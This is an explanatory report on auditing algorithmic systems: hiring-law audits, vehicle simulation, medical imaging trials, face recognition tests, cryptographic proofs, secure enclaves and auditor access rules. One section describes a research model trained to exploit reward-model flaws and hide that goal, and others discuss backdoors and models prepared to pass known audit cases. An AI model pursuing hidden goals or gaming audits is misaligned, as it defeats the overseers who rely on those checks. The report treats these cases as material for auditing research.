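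Employers may also choose which audits to publish. Nearly all the ratios in the students' collection were above 0.8. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers inferred that companies post favorable audits and withhold bad ones, since a bad one could attract a lawsuit. That is plausible but unproven. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers publish unfavorable figures.

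In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 percent never reached the department.

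Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which performs many of these audits. The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to look for violations without a complaint or to investigate all 17 potential violations. The department's review had covered only companies already known to have published an audit, so it could not have found employers that published none.

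Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that its priorities include algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement would make more employers publish audits, but an audit based on random scores would still be uninformative unless the city also set a standard for test data.

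### Simulated driving in Europe

The European Union requires much more evidence before a manufacturer can use artificial tests. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, lets manufacturers use simulation to help show that a vehicle is safe, but only after they show that the simulator is credible. The steps below come from the original text, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended.

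1. The manufacturer states what the simulator is for, which driving conditions it covers and what it leaves out. It also justifies how far simulated and real results may differ.
2. It documents the real measurements it used to adjust and check the simulator, keeps every version that produced evidence for approval, and explains why its staff are competent.
3. It looks for coding mistakes and numerical errors, then varies the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most.
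4. It compares simulated results with real ones, using measures such as how often the sensors detect an object or when the vehicle starts to brake. The differences must stay within limits it has set in advance.
5. It estimates the remaining uncertainty and adds a safety margin where necessary.
6. It gives the approval authority a "simulation handbook" with all this evidence. The authority assesses the handbook and may carry out its own physical tests.

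How closely the simulator matches track tests determines what the manufacturer can use it for. Suppose that in 50 runs on a test track, a van traveled up to 0.6 meters farther before stopping than the simulator had predicted. If the simulated van stops 1 meter short of a pedestrian under comparable conditions, the manufacturer might allow a margin of at least 0.6 meters, leaving at most 0.4 meters of clearance. It could then run thousands of simulated variations at similar speeds on similar roads without repeating each one on the track. If all 50 track runs were on dry asphalt, however, they would not justify using the simulator for tests on ice.

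This approach works because engineers understand brakes, tires and radar well enough to calculate what will happen between the tested cases. They know much less about how a frightened pedestrian will move. A simulator also tests only the situations someone thought to include. Cruise's taxi dragged a woman trapped underneath it. Even a simulator with perfect physics would have revealed that fault only if engineers had simulated a person under the car.

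The manufacturer also builds the simulator, chooses the scenarios for comparison and sets the limits on acceptable differences. The authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgment of the team's expertise with its own, and it does not have to carry out physical tests. An authority that only reads the handbook therefore relies on evidence the manufacturer selected.

Monitoring on the road provides another check. Manufacturers must report serious accidents without delay and some other safety problems within a month. Each year they must also show that the vehicles' performance on the road is consistent with the pre-sale assessment. Authorities can ask for the data behind these reports, and manufacturers should tell the approval authority if they processed the data before handing it over. This disclosure would help an authority notice an edited crash record, but it depends on the manufacturer's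 honesty.

The United Nations has adopted a similar approach for a wider group of countries. On June 24, 2026, its vehicle regulation forum approved the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must make a structured argument, called a safety case, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A related proposal combines simulation with track tests, road tests and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The draft relied on this kind of overall assurance, with internal and external audits, instead of explicit performance targets (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

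These rules are sensibly designed, but the UN regulation is too new to have a track record. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers send their annual reports to authorities, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the simulators have predicted performance on the road.

### A simulated trial of breast imaging

In 2018, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, published a direct comparison between a simulated trial and a human one. In the study, called VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation), they tested whether digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices, could replace ordinary digital mammography for finding signs of cancer.

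The researchers' software generated 2,986 artificial breasts with the range of sizes and densities found among women who attend screening. It inserted either masses with spiky edges or clusters of tiny calcium deposits, both of which can indicate cancer. It then calculated how X-rays would pass through the tissue to the detector, with and without these signs, and produced images like those each machine would make. A computer program read the images in place of radiologists.

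The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen image with a sign of cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. They compared their results with those of a human trial that had already supplied evidence for the FDA's review of a tomosynthesis machine. The table shows how much higher the AUC was with tomosynthesis than with mammography, with standard errors in parentheses.

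| Sign of cancer | Simulated trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcium deposits | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

The researchers concluded that the trials were consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcium deposits in both. For masses, the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance. The results for calcium deposits agree less well, since the simulation found a small benefit of 0.027 and the human trial found a small loss, although that loss could have been due to chance. The human trial's 95 percent interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.02, so the simulated benefit falls just outside it. A regulator with only the simulation would have been right about masses but might have been too optimistic about calcium deposits.

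The comparison was possible because the human trial had tested the same question about the same two kinds of imaging, and the researchers could model its equipment in detail. X-rays also obey well-understood physical laws, so the software did not have to learn what an image would look like from earlier patients. The FDA's own researchers ran the simulation and released their code, so the result did not depend on a manufacturer's choices.

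VICTRE is one comparison, and the human results already existed when the researchers published theirs, so it is weaker evidence than a series of forecasts registered before the human trials. The simulation also compared only how well the two techniques reveal particular signs in an image, not whether women who have tomosynthesis live longer, which would also depend on further tests, treatment and the growth of real tumors.

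### Face recognition tests with secret photographs

NIST has tested face recognition software for many years without giving developers the test data. Developers send compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST tests it on its own computers, using real photographs from government agencies. This protects the developers' trade secrets and gives the people in the photographs more privacy. It also prevents developers from adjusting their software to fit the test photographs.

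In a 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. It measured how often each algorithm wrongly matched two different people. For many algorithms, this error was 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. The size of the difference varied a lot between developers, and some of the more accurate algorithms showed little or none. NIST could not have compared developers this way if each had designed its own test.

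The results have also helped regulators check companies' claims to customers. When the FTC challenged IntelliVision's claim that its face recognition software was unbiased, it cited NIST results showing that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth.

But NIST tests the software that developers send, which may not be the version they sell. Many of its test photographs show people facing the camera for a visa or police record. A customer may use blurry images from a ceiling camera, set a looser threshold for a match, or have untrained staff act on the results. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used poor-quality images to identify suspected shoplifters, without testing the system's accuracy, and that its staff had wrongly accused customers. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. Even an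 excellent NIST score would not have ruled out failures like these, because they depend on how the customer uses the software.

### Could this work for hiring, lending or language models?

| Condition | New York test data | EU vehicle simulation | VICTRE | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with real cases | Not required | Required, mostly by the manufacturer | One human trial | The test photographs are real |
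| Narrow question | Yes, selection rates | Yes, within stated driving conditions | Yes | Yes, matching errors |
| Known mechanism | No | Largely, except for human behavior | Yes, for the imaging | Not needed |
| Independent control | An outside auditor, but anyone may supply the data | Limited: authorities may run tests | FDA researchers | NIST |
| Monitoring in use | A new audit each year | Required | None, as a research study | Repeated software tests, not monitoring of customers |

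The easiest of these conditions to meet is having a narrow question. An auditor can ask whether a hiring tool selects women at least 0.8 times as often as men for a particular job, or whether a lender's chatbot gives customers the wrong reason for a refusal. Both questions are as specific as anything in VICTRE. The question of whether a general-purpose chatbot is safe is much too broad for any one test, and an auditor would have to divide it into many smaller questions.

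A bigger obstacle is that no law of physics can tell an auditor who will apply for a job or how applicants' qualifications vary, and a hiring tool's selection rates depend on both. Synthetic tables often get this information wrong, as the Oxford simulations showed. With a language model, the auditor also has to predict what users will type. An auditor with access to a hiring tool can still find out whether a name affects the score, without a theory of how the tool works, by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. These résumés can be artificial, as long as they are realistic enough for the tool to treat them normally.

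To check whether a lender's artificial applicants are accurate, an auditor needs the log of real ones, and could then audit that log instead. Comparison with real cases helps carmakers more because a few track tests can support thousands of simulated drives, as long as the physics stays the same, whereas a lender's applicants may change within months. Artificial applicants are most useful before a new tool has any records. New York could require auditors to compare each test-data audit with the tool's first real results, which would gradually show which ways of making test data work. OpenAI already does something similar for language models by comparing forecasts from its deployment simulations with rates after release.

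Independent control could work well for lending. A regulator could hold past loan applications with their repayment records and run each lender's model on them, as NIST does with photographs. Credit reports have fairly standard fields, though lenders often add other information. But the results would not describe each lender's own customers. The earlier model, which approves 70 percent of applicants with permanent jobs and 30 percent of the rest, gave a ratio of 0.75 among the lender's own applicants. If 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B have permanent jobs in the regulator's data, the ratio there would be 0.93. To correct for this, the regulator would need at least the lender's applicant totals.

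Hiring tools are harder to compare because jobs differ and the tools use different kinds of information, from résumés to recorded interviews. But one vendor often supplies many employers, so a single test could serve them all. Language model testers can write secret prompts, but they usually send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. NIST avoids this by having developers send it their software. Developers of the largest models are reluctant to do that, so testers may have to replace their prompts after each use.

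Monitoring is practical in all three fields because employers, lenders and chatbot companies can record what their systems do. It can't protect the first people affected, so a regulator may still want artificial tests before release. But monitoring limits how long anyone has to rely on those tests. A lender with 5,000 applicants a year from each of two groups would have about 400 from each after a month. If the approval rates were 60 and 45 percent, that would be enough to measure the gap to within about 7 percentage points.

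## Can cryptography or secure hardware vouch for data the auditor never sees?

NIST can test face recognition because developers trust it with their software and government agencies trust it with their photographs. A lender and its auditor may have no third party they both trust. Four techniques could still let the auditor learn the approval rates in the lender's 10,000 applications without seeing the applications. In remote analysis, the auditor sends questions to the lender's server. In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a result from data that none of them sees in full. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender does the calculation and proves that it did so correctly. A secure enclave does the calculation in a part of a processor that is sealed off from everyone.

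These techniques can protect the records, and some can also guarantee that the calculations are correct. But none can show on its own that the lender supplied its real and complete log. A dishonest lender can supply flattering records and get a correctly calculated result, so the auditor also needs evidence from applicants, credit bureaus or other outsiders.

### Remote analysis

The lender loads its log onto a server, and the auditor queries it instead of downloading the records. If the auditor asks for the number of approvals in each group, the server might return 3,000 and 2,250, plus or minus a little random noise. The noise barely affects the rates in groups this large. The auditor can also ask follow-up questions, such as whether the gap persists among applicants with permanent jobs, which is one reason Zaccour and colleagues recommend remote analysis.

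Social media companies have tried this through the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, online platforms and civil society groups formed after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Its members negotiated over how to let outsiders study the platforms' algorithms, but worried about privacy, security and trade secrets, according to *OpenMined*, a profile published by the UK government. In 2022 they began working with OpenMined, an organization that develops PySyft, free software for remote analysis.

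LinkedIn then let outside researchers query about 70 million rows of data on what its recommendation algorithm had shown people, according to OpenDP, whose software protected individual users' privacy. Researchers also audited Dailymotion, a French video platform. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the Dailymotion pilot as the first use of an integrated tool of this kind for outside research on social media. Counting rows takes little computing, so most of the cost is probably in building the software and negotiating access. OpenMined reports that Microsoft pledged $500,000 to support the research.

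The auditor has to trust the lender to load the real log and to run each question on it unaltered. With PySyft, too, companies load the information onto the server themselves, according to OpenMined's *PySyft featured in UK DSIT Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*. Remote analysis therefore works well with an honest lender that is worried about privacy, but it would not expose a lender that loaded only its 2,000 most flattering applications.

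### Secure multiparty computation

Multiparty computation is most useful when no single organization holds all the data. Many lenders, for example, don't know their applicants' race. Suppose each applicant's device codes group A as 0 and group B as 1, then splits the code into two numbers, one for the lender and one for a regulator. For someone in group B, it might send the lender a random number, 61,482, and the regulator 38,519. These add up to 100,001, and the last five digits, 00001, give the code for group B. Either number alone looks random, so neither organization learns the applicant's group.

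At the end of the year, the lender tells the regulator which application numbers it approved. Each adds up its own numbers for those applications, then they combine the two sums and keep the last five digits. The result, 2,250, is the number of approvals in group B. The same procedure for all 10,000 applications gives 5,000, the size of group B, so the group's approval rate is 45 percent.

This protects applicants only if the lender and the regulator don't pool their numbers. The lender could also lie about which applications it approved, and the calculation would still work. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes an earlier proposal that goes further. Applicants split only their sensitive details, which the company and the regulator use to train a fair model together. The regulator can later check whether the company's decisions match that model.

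Addition requires little communication between the parties, but more complicated calculations require them to exchange a great deal of data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that training a small image classifier with protection against cheating participants might require exchanging up to 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes), which would cost $450,000 in network charges. An auditor who needs only approval rates can avoid almost all of this data exchange and its cost.

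### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the lender's arithmetic. For example, the lender could prove that its disparate impact ratio is at least 0.8.

1. Commitment: the lender combines its log with a secret random number, calculates a fingerprint of the result and publishes it. The random number prevents the auditor from guessing possible logs and comparing their fingerprints.
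2. Computation: the lender counts the approvals, a and b, among the A and B applicants in the two groups. It then checks that 5 × b × A is at least 4 × a × B, which is the 0.8 test rearranged to avoid division.
3. Proof: software turns this calculation into equations. For example, each decision d must satisfy d × (1 − d) = 0, so it can only be 0 or 1, and each running total must equal the previous total plus the next decision. The lender's software encodes the log and the totals as polynomials, then produces a short proof that they satisfy the equations and match the fingerprint.
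4. Verification: the auditor's software checks the polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false claim would almost certainly fail.

With the full log, 5 × 2,250 × 5,000 is 56.25 million, which is less than 4 × 3,000 × 5,000, or 60 million, so the lender fails the test and can't produce a valid proof. If the lender had passed, the auditor would have learned that the ratio was at least 0.8 without seeing any individual application.

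The auditor doesn't have to trust anyone to do the computation correctly, but does have to trust the cryptography and the software. Some systems also need a shared set of numbers generated securely in advance. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, can use a set that more than 75 parties contributed to, and that set is secure if at least one of them was honest. ZkAudit hides the model's weights but reveals its general design.

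A proof about a neural network has to cover every calculation inside it, whereas a proof about a log requires only counting. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate stating how much another person's finances could differ from theirs before the model might decide differently, whatever that person's sex or similar attributes. The networks in the paper had no more than ten hidden units. OATH, a system by Franzese and colleagues, measures the gap between groups and proves only a random share of the model's decisions. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) calculates fairness from the model's weights and summary information about its inputs, without running the model on individual records.

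| System | Model | Measured or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, FairProof | Tiny networks | 1.17 minutes per applicant on German credit data |
| Franzese and colleagues, OATH | Logistic regression, a simple scoring formula | About 0.25 seconds per applicant, then 83 minutes to audit 7,600 decisions |
| Franzese and colleagues, OATH | 42.5 million parameters | An estimated 9.7 seconds per decision |
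| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, ZkAudit | Image classifier | $108 for a demographic audit of 1,020 images |
| Zhang and Dong, FairZK | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

These systems prove different things and were run on different machines, so their figures can't be used to rank them. The $108 audit used photographs of flowers, so that figure shows the cost of the computation but not how well it finds discrimination. Checking a proof is much faster than making one, and takes about 10 milliseconds for ZkAudit.

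Proving how a company trained a model is much harder than proving what the finished model does, because training takes far more computation and often involves randomness, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). In ZkAudit, proving one training step for a single image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists several newer systems for language models. One, VeriLoRA, needs 122 to 249 seconds for each step of fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model, and a run can have thousands of steps. Another uses sampled proofs to check the answers of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

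In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the company proves that its finished language model reaches a stated score on data the auditor chose, instead of proving the training itself. For most audits, this is also more useful than a proof of training, because people affected by a model need to know what it does.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave can run ordinary software, so it avoids most of the computation that proofs require. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how an audit could use one. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the code inside and signs it with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The lender and the auditor check this signature to confirm that the enclave is running the code they agreed on. The lender then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and test cases. The enclave decrypts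 everything, runs the test and releases the result with a signed record containing fingerprints of the model, the program and the test data.

When an audit runs in an enclave, the lender never sees the auditor's test cases, so the auditor can reuse them. In a typical zero-knowledge audit, the lender has to see the cases to run its model on them. If the lender also runs the model in an enclave when serving customers, they can check that an answer came from the audited model.

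Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarizing and toxic answers. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip. Switching from the graphics chip to an ordinary processor raised the cost to $2.61, and the enclave then roughly doubled it. The researchers expect graphics chips that support enclaves to reduce the extra cost to about fivefold. A lender's scoring model is so much smaller that even the prototype's overhead would hardly matter.

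Fitting the model in the enclave's memory also required compressing it. The compressed version answered 51.4 percent of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the full version. The enclave can prove that the compressed version was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If customers use the full version, the auditor needs separate evidence that the result applies to it.

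The auditor and the lender both have to trust the company that made the hardware, which in this experiment was Amazon. OpenMined had already used enclaves for AI evaluation in 2023, but Schnabl and colleagues consider that system less general and harder to reproduce.

### How a true proof can mislead

The lender's 2,000 applications from people with long credit histories included 700 approvals among 1,000 people in group A and 630 among 1,000 in group B. If the lender commits to this file instead of its full log, it passes the test, because 5 × 630 × 1,000 (3.15 million) is greater than 4 × 700 × 1,000 (2.8 million). The auditor's software will correctly accept the proof, since the ratio is at least 0.8 in the committed records. But the ratio is 0.75 across the year, so the proof doesn't show how the lender treats its applicants overall.

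An enclave or a multiparty computation would give the same answer if the lender supplied the same file. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that a complete audit must separately confirm that the input data are valid. FairZK doesn't depend on any particular dataset, but someone still has to confirm that the summary information it uses describes real applicants.

A proof about a model can mislead in a similar way if the company knows the test cases in advance. The company can prepare its model to pass on the known audit data even though the model performs much worse on new cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable to this. Under the paper's remedy, the company first commits to its model, then the auditor draws fresh test cases, and then the company produces its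 proof.

They also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. With n fresh cases and a tolerance of δ, the chance of a misleading result is at most:

2 × e^(−2 × n × δ²)

Suppose the lender's model is allowed to be wrong about at most 15 percent of applicants, and the auditor tests it on 10,000 cases with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The model passes if it is wrong in at most 17 percent of the test cases. A model with a true error rate above 19 percent has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing.

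But 10,000 cases is as many as this lender handles in a year, and the auditor needs to know the right answer for each. The cases must also resemble the lender's applicants. Once the lender has seen these cases, the auditor needs new ones for the next audit.

### Connecting the proof to real decisions

Fresh test cases help an auditor check claims about a model. To check a claim about how the lender treated its applicants, the auditor has to connect the committed log to real events.

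The lender can start by committing to each application and decision on the day it decides, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the record. At the end of the year there are 10,000 dated fingerprints, so the lender can no longer pick 2,000 flattering records or turn old refusals into approvals. But it could still have recorded a refusal as an approval on the day, or left an application out from the start.

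Receipts make this harder. In OATH, the applicant signs the application, and the lender signs its decision and sends it back. The applicant's device then calculates a fingerprint of the application, the decision and a shared random number, and sends it to the auditor. The auditor learns nothing about the applicant from the fingerprint, but the lender must later account for every fingerprint the auditor received. If the applicant and the lender disagree about what happened, the signatures show who is lying. All this takes about a quarter of a second.

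At the end of the year, the lender proves the size of the gap across all its recorded decisions. The auditor then picks the same number of decisions at random from each group. For each one, the lender has to prove that the record matches the applicant's fingerprint and that the committed model really gave that answer. If the lender has changed the gap by ε and the auditor checks k decisions per group, the chance of catching it is at least:

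1 − (1 − ε/2)^k

To raise its ratio from 0.75 to 0.8, the lender would have to hide at least 3 points of the gap. With 200 checks per group, the auditor would catch this at least 95 percent of the time. OATH's tests used 3,800 checks per group, enough to catch even a one-point change almost every time.

Honest lenders can fail these checks too. If a loan officer overrules the model, the applicant's receipt shows the officer's decision, which won't match the model's output. The lender would need to record such decisions separately, and the auditor would need to include them in the approval rates.

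Franzese and colleagues assume that the lender can't create fake applicants, and the audit would be unreliable if it could. If the lender invented 289 approved applicants in group B, each with a proper receipt, that group's approval rate would rise from 45 to 48 percent and the ratio would reach 0.8. They also assume that applicants don't lie about themselves and that nobody colludes. In practice, many applicants would use an app or website that the lender built, so the auditor would have to check that it sends every fingerprint.

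Signatures from outside organizations can make it harder for a lender to invent applicants. A credit bureau could sign each credit report it sends to the lender. The lender could then prove that every application in its log comes with a signed report, without revealing any of the reports. To invent 289 applicants, the lender would need 289 genuine reports on different people. The bureau could also sign the total number of reports, so that the lender couldn't leave any out. But the bureau's signature would not cover the lender's decision or the applicant's group, and the bureau can make mistakes.

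Luck and colleagues suggest a version for training data in which each person signs their own record with a separate key. The company would then prove that no key appears twice, so it couldn't duplicate some people's records. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of manipulation.

The auditor may also need to check some records directly. OATH's spot checks compare one record with another, but they can't show whether the applicant exists or whether the lender paid out the loan. To find out, the auditor could phone randomly chosen applicants or look at payment records, though a few people would give up some privacy. If 1 percent of the records are false, 200 such checks have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance is 18 percent.

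Even together, these remedies would miss people whom an automatic filter turns away before they can apply, because those people have no receipt either.

### When the hardware or the cryptography fails

The lender may own the computer that contains the enclave, which gives it ample opportunity to attack the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack that researchers have demonstrated. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. In a memory aliasing attack, the attacker makes the processor treat two addresses as the same piece of memory. The enclave's signed record identifies its firmware, so an auditor can reject versions with known faults, but this doesn't protect against faults nobody has reported.

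Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers makes a false result harder to produce, because the auditor can compare the results. But it also puts the lender's secrets in more places, and an attacker has to break into only one to steal them.

Commitments and proofs rely on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, nobody can solve in a reasonable time. If a lender could find two logs with the same fingerprint, it could commit to one and later present the other. If someone could forge signatures, receipts would no longer show what the lender had told each applicant.

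On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so an auditor can't tell from the announcement whether a particular audit system is affected. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They said they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

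Newer cryptography can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, but it is a reason to design audit systems so that their algorithms are easy to replace.

Evidence that depends on an old algorithm remains vulnerable after the algorithm is replaced. A court might need to rely on a 2026 loan receipt several years later, when it may be possible to forge one. If an independent organization stored a dated copy of the receipt's fingerprint in 2026, a lender that later learned to forge signatures still couldn't backdate a new receipt without the organization's help. The lender would also have to keep its original records so that an auditor could repeat the calculation with newer cryptography.

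## What access do laws and AI companies give to outside auditors?

Cryptography and secure hardware can protect a lender's log, but they can't make the lender supply the right one. To get it, an auditor needs a legal right or an agreement with the lender. The most important terms are who chooses the material, who can ask for more, who can redact or delay the findings, and who can end the audit. If the lender controls all of these, the auditor may get only the 2,000 applications that make the lender look good and never learn about the other 8,000.

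### Proposals for controlled access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed a compromise between publishing a powerful AI model and keeping it secret. A developer can't take back published weights, and keeping the model private prevents useful work as well as misuse. Under structured access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it through an interface. The developer can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

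Shevlane was mainly concerned with users, but the same approach can serve auditors. For example, the interface could let an auditor study a model's internal signals but not copy its weights. But the developer runs the interface. Unless a contract or law prevents it, the developer can cut off an auditor who asks awkward questions as easily as a user who asks for help with a crime.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problem that anyone who receives a copy of a file can use it for any purpose. It is also hard to share one fact without sharing others that come with it. A lender that sends an auditor its applications to show its approval rates also reveals its customers' debts. The paper describes five properties that would let people share only what a task requires. For the lender's audit, they would mean:

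- Input privacy: the auditor learns the approval rates without seeing any applications.
- Output privacy: nobody can work out an individual's decision from the published rates.
- Input verification: the auditor can check that the applications are genuine.
- Output verification: the auditor can check that the calculation was correct.
- Flow governance: the lender can't change the rules about who learns what on its own.

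Remote analysis and enclaves mostly help keep inputs private and outputs correct. If auditors are given curated data, input verification has failed. A lender that can stop an audit halfway has too much control over the flow of information.

Casper and colleagues are more concerned with how deeply an auditor can examine a model. An auditor with only black-box access can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones to test. They can miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, the model itself may be safe, or a filter may be blocking an unsafe model's answers, which matters if someone finds a way around the filter.

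Auditors with access to a model's internals can search more efficiently. They can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then use the result to look for inputs that cause failures. Retraining the model slightly can reveal harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. Documents, source code and the developer's own test results help auditors decide where to look.

In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for some questions, since an auditor can calculate the lender's approval gap from a complete log without seeing any code. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, extra queries also helped more than deeper access did in measuring gaps between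 groups. But testing inputs and outputs is much less useful for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for.

Security is a stronger objection, because every outsider with access gives attackers another target. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

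Auditors can reduce this risk by limiting what each person knows. METR's confidentiality measures have six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, a form of structured access in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights.

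Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an auditor may need to hide its test questions from the developer. This is harder when the auditor works at the developer's offices. An auditor who uses the developer's computers is less likely to leak the model, but may reveal the tests to the developer.

### A model with a hidden goal

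Anthropic ran an exercise in 2025 that gives some evidence of how much access matters. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers gave a language model a goal that it would not readily reveal.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person. The researchers first trained a chatbot on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The chatbot also began to exploit flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested it had learned a general goal of getting high scores, regardless of what the user wanted.

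Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying prompts meant to expose the goal, and using tools that link the model's internal signals to recognizable concepts.

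The result supports the argument that black-box access is insufficient, but the experiment was small. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The other three teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also included documents that explicitly described the flaws. An auditor of an ordinary model might search its training data and find nothing so clear.

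The teams knew they were looking for a fault, and the training data they could access included documents with evidence of it. A company that wanted to hide a similar problem could provide the weights but leave such documents out of the training data it shared.

### Platform audits and data access in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. They must not hamper the audit or put undue pressure on the auditor.

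On paper, this duty is much better than an offer of selected files. An auditor who suspects that a platform has left something out can demand it, and the platform can't end the duty by dismissing the auditor. If the auditor still can't examine part of the system, the audit report must explain why. The platform can remove confidential information from the published version, but must send regulators the complete report and its reasons for the cuts.

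The platform chooses the auditor, however, and could choose a less demanding one next time. The law limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result. A firm also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after an audit. Only regulators can fine a platform that withholds records from its auditor, and they first have to learn that something is missing. The earliest audits came out in late 2024, so the first platforms covered by the rules were due for a third round in late 2026.

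The Act also gives researchers a way to get a platform's internal data without being hired by the platform. They apply to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many large platforms is Ireland. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and protect the data. Their project must help people understand risks to society as a whole, such as threats to elections or public health. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data.

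The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It then has to suggest another way to provide the data, or other data that would be good enough for the research. A platform could suggest synthetic records, but the regulator decides whether to accept them, and could use evidence like the Oxford simulations to reject them for a study of gaps between groups.

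Researchers have been able to use this route for just over a year, since its detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. The rules require platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold. The catalogues help researchers decide what to request, but because the platforms write them, anyone who relies on them alone may miss data they leave out. Researchers also have to describe their projects in advance, which could alert a platform to data it might want to clean up before sharing.

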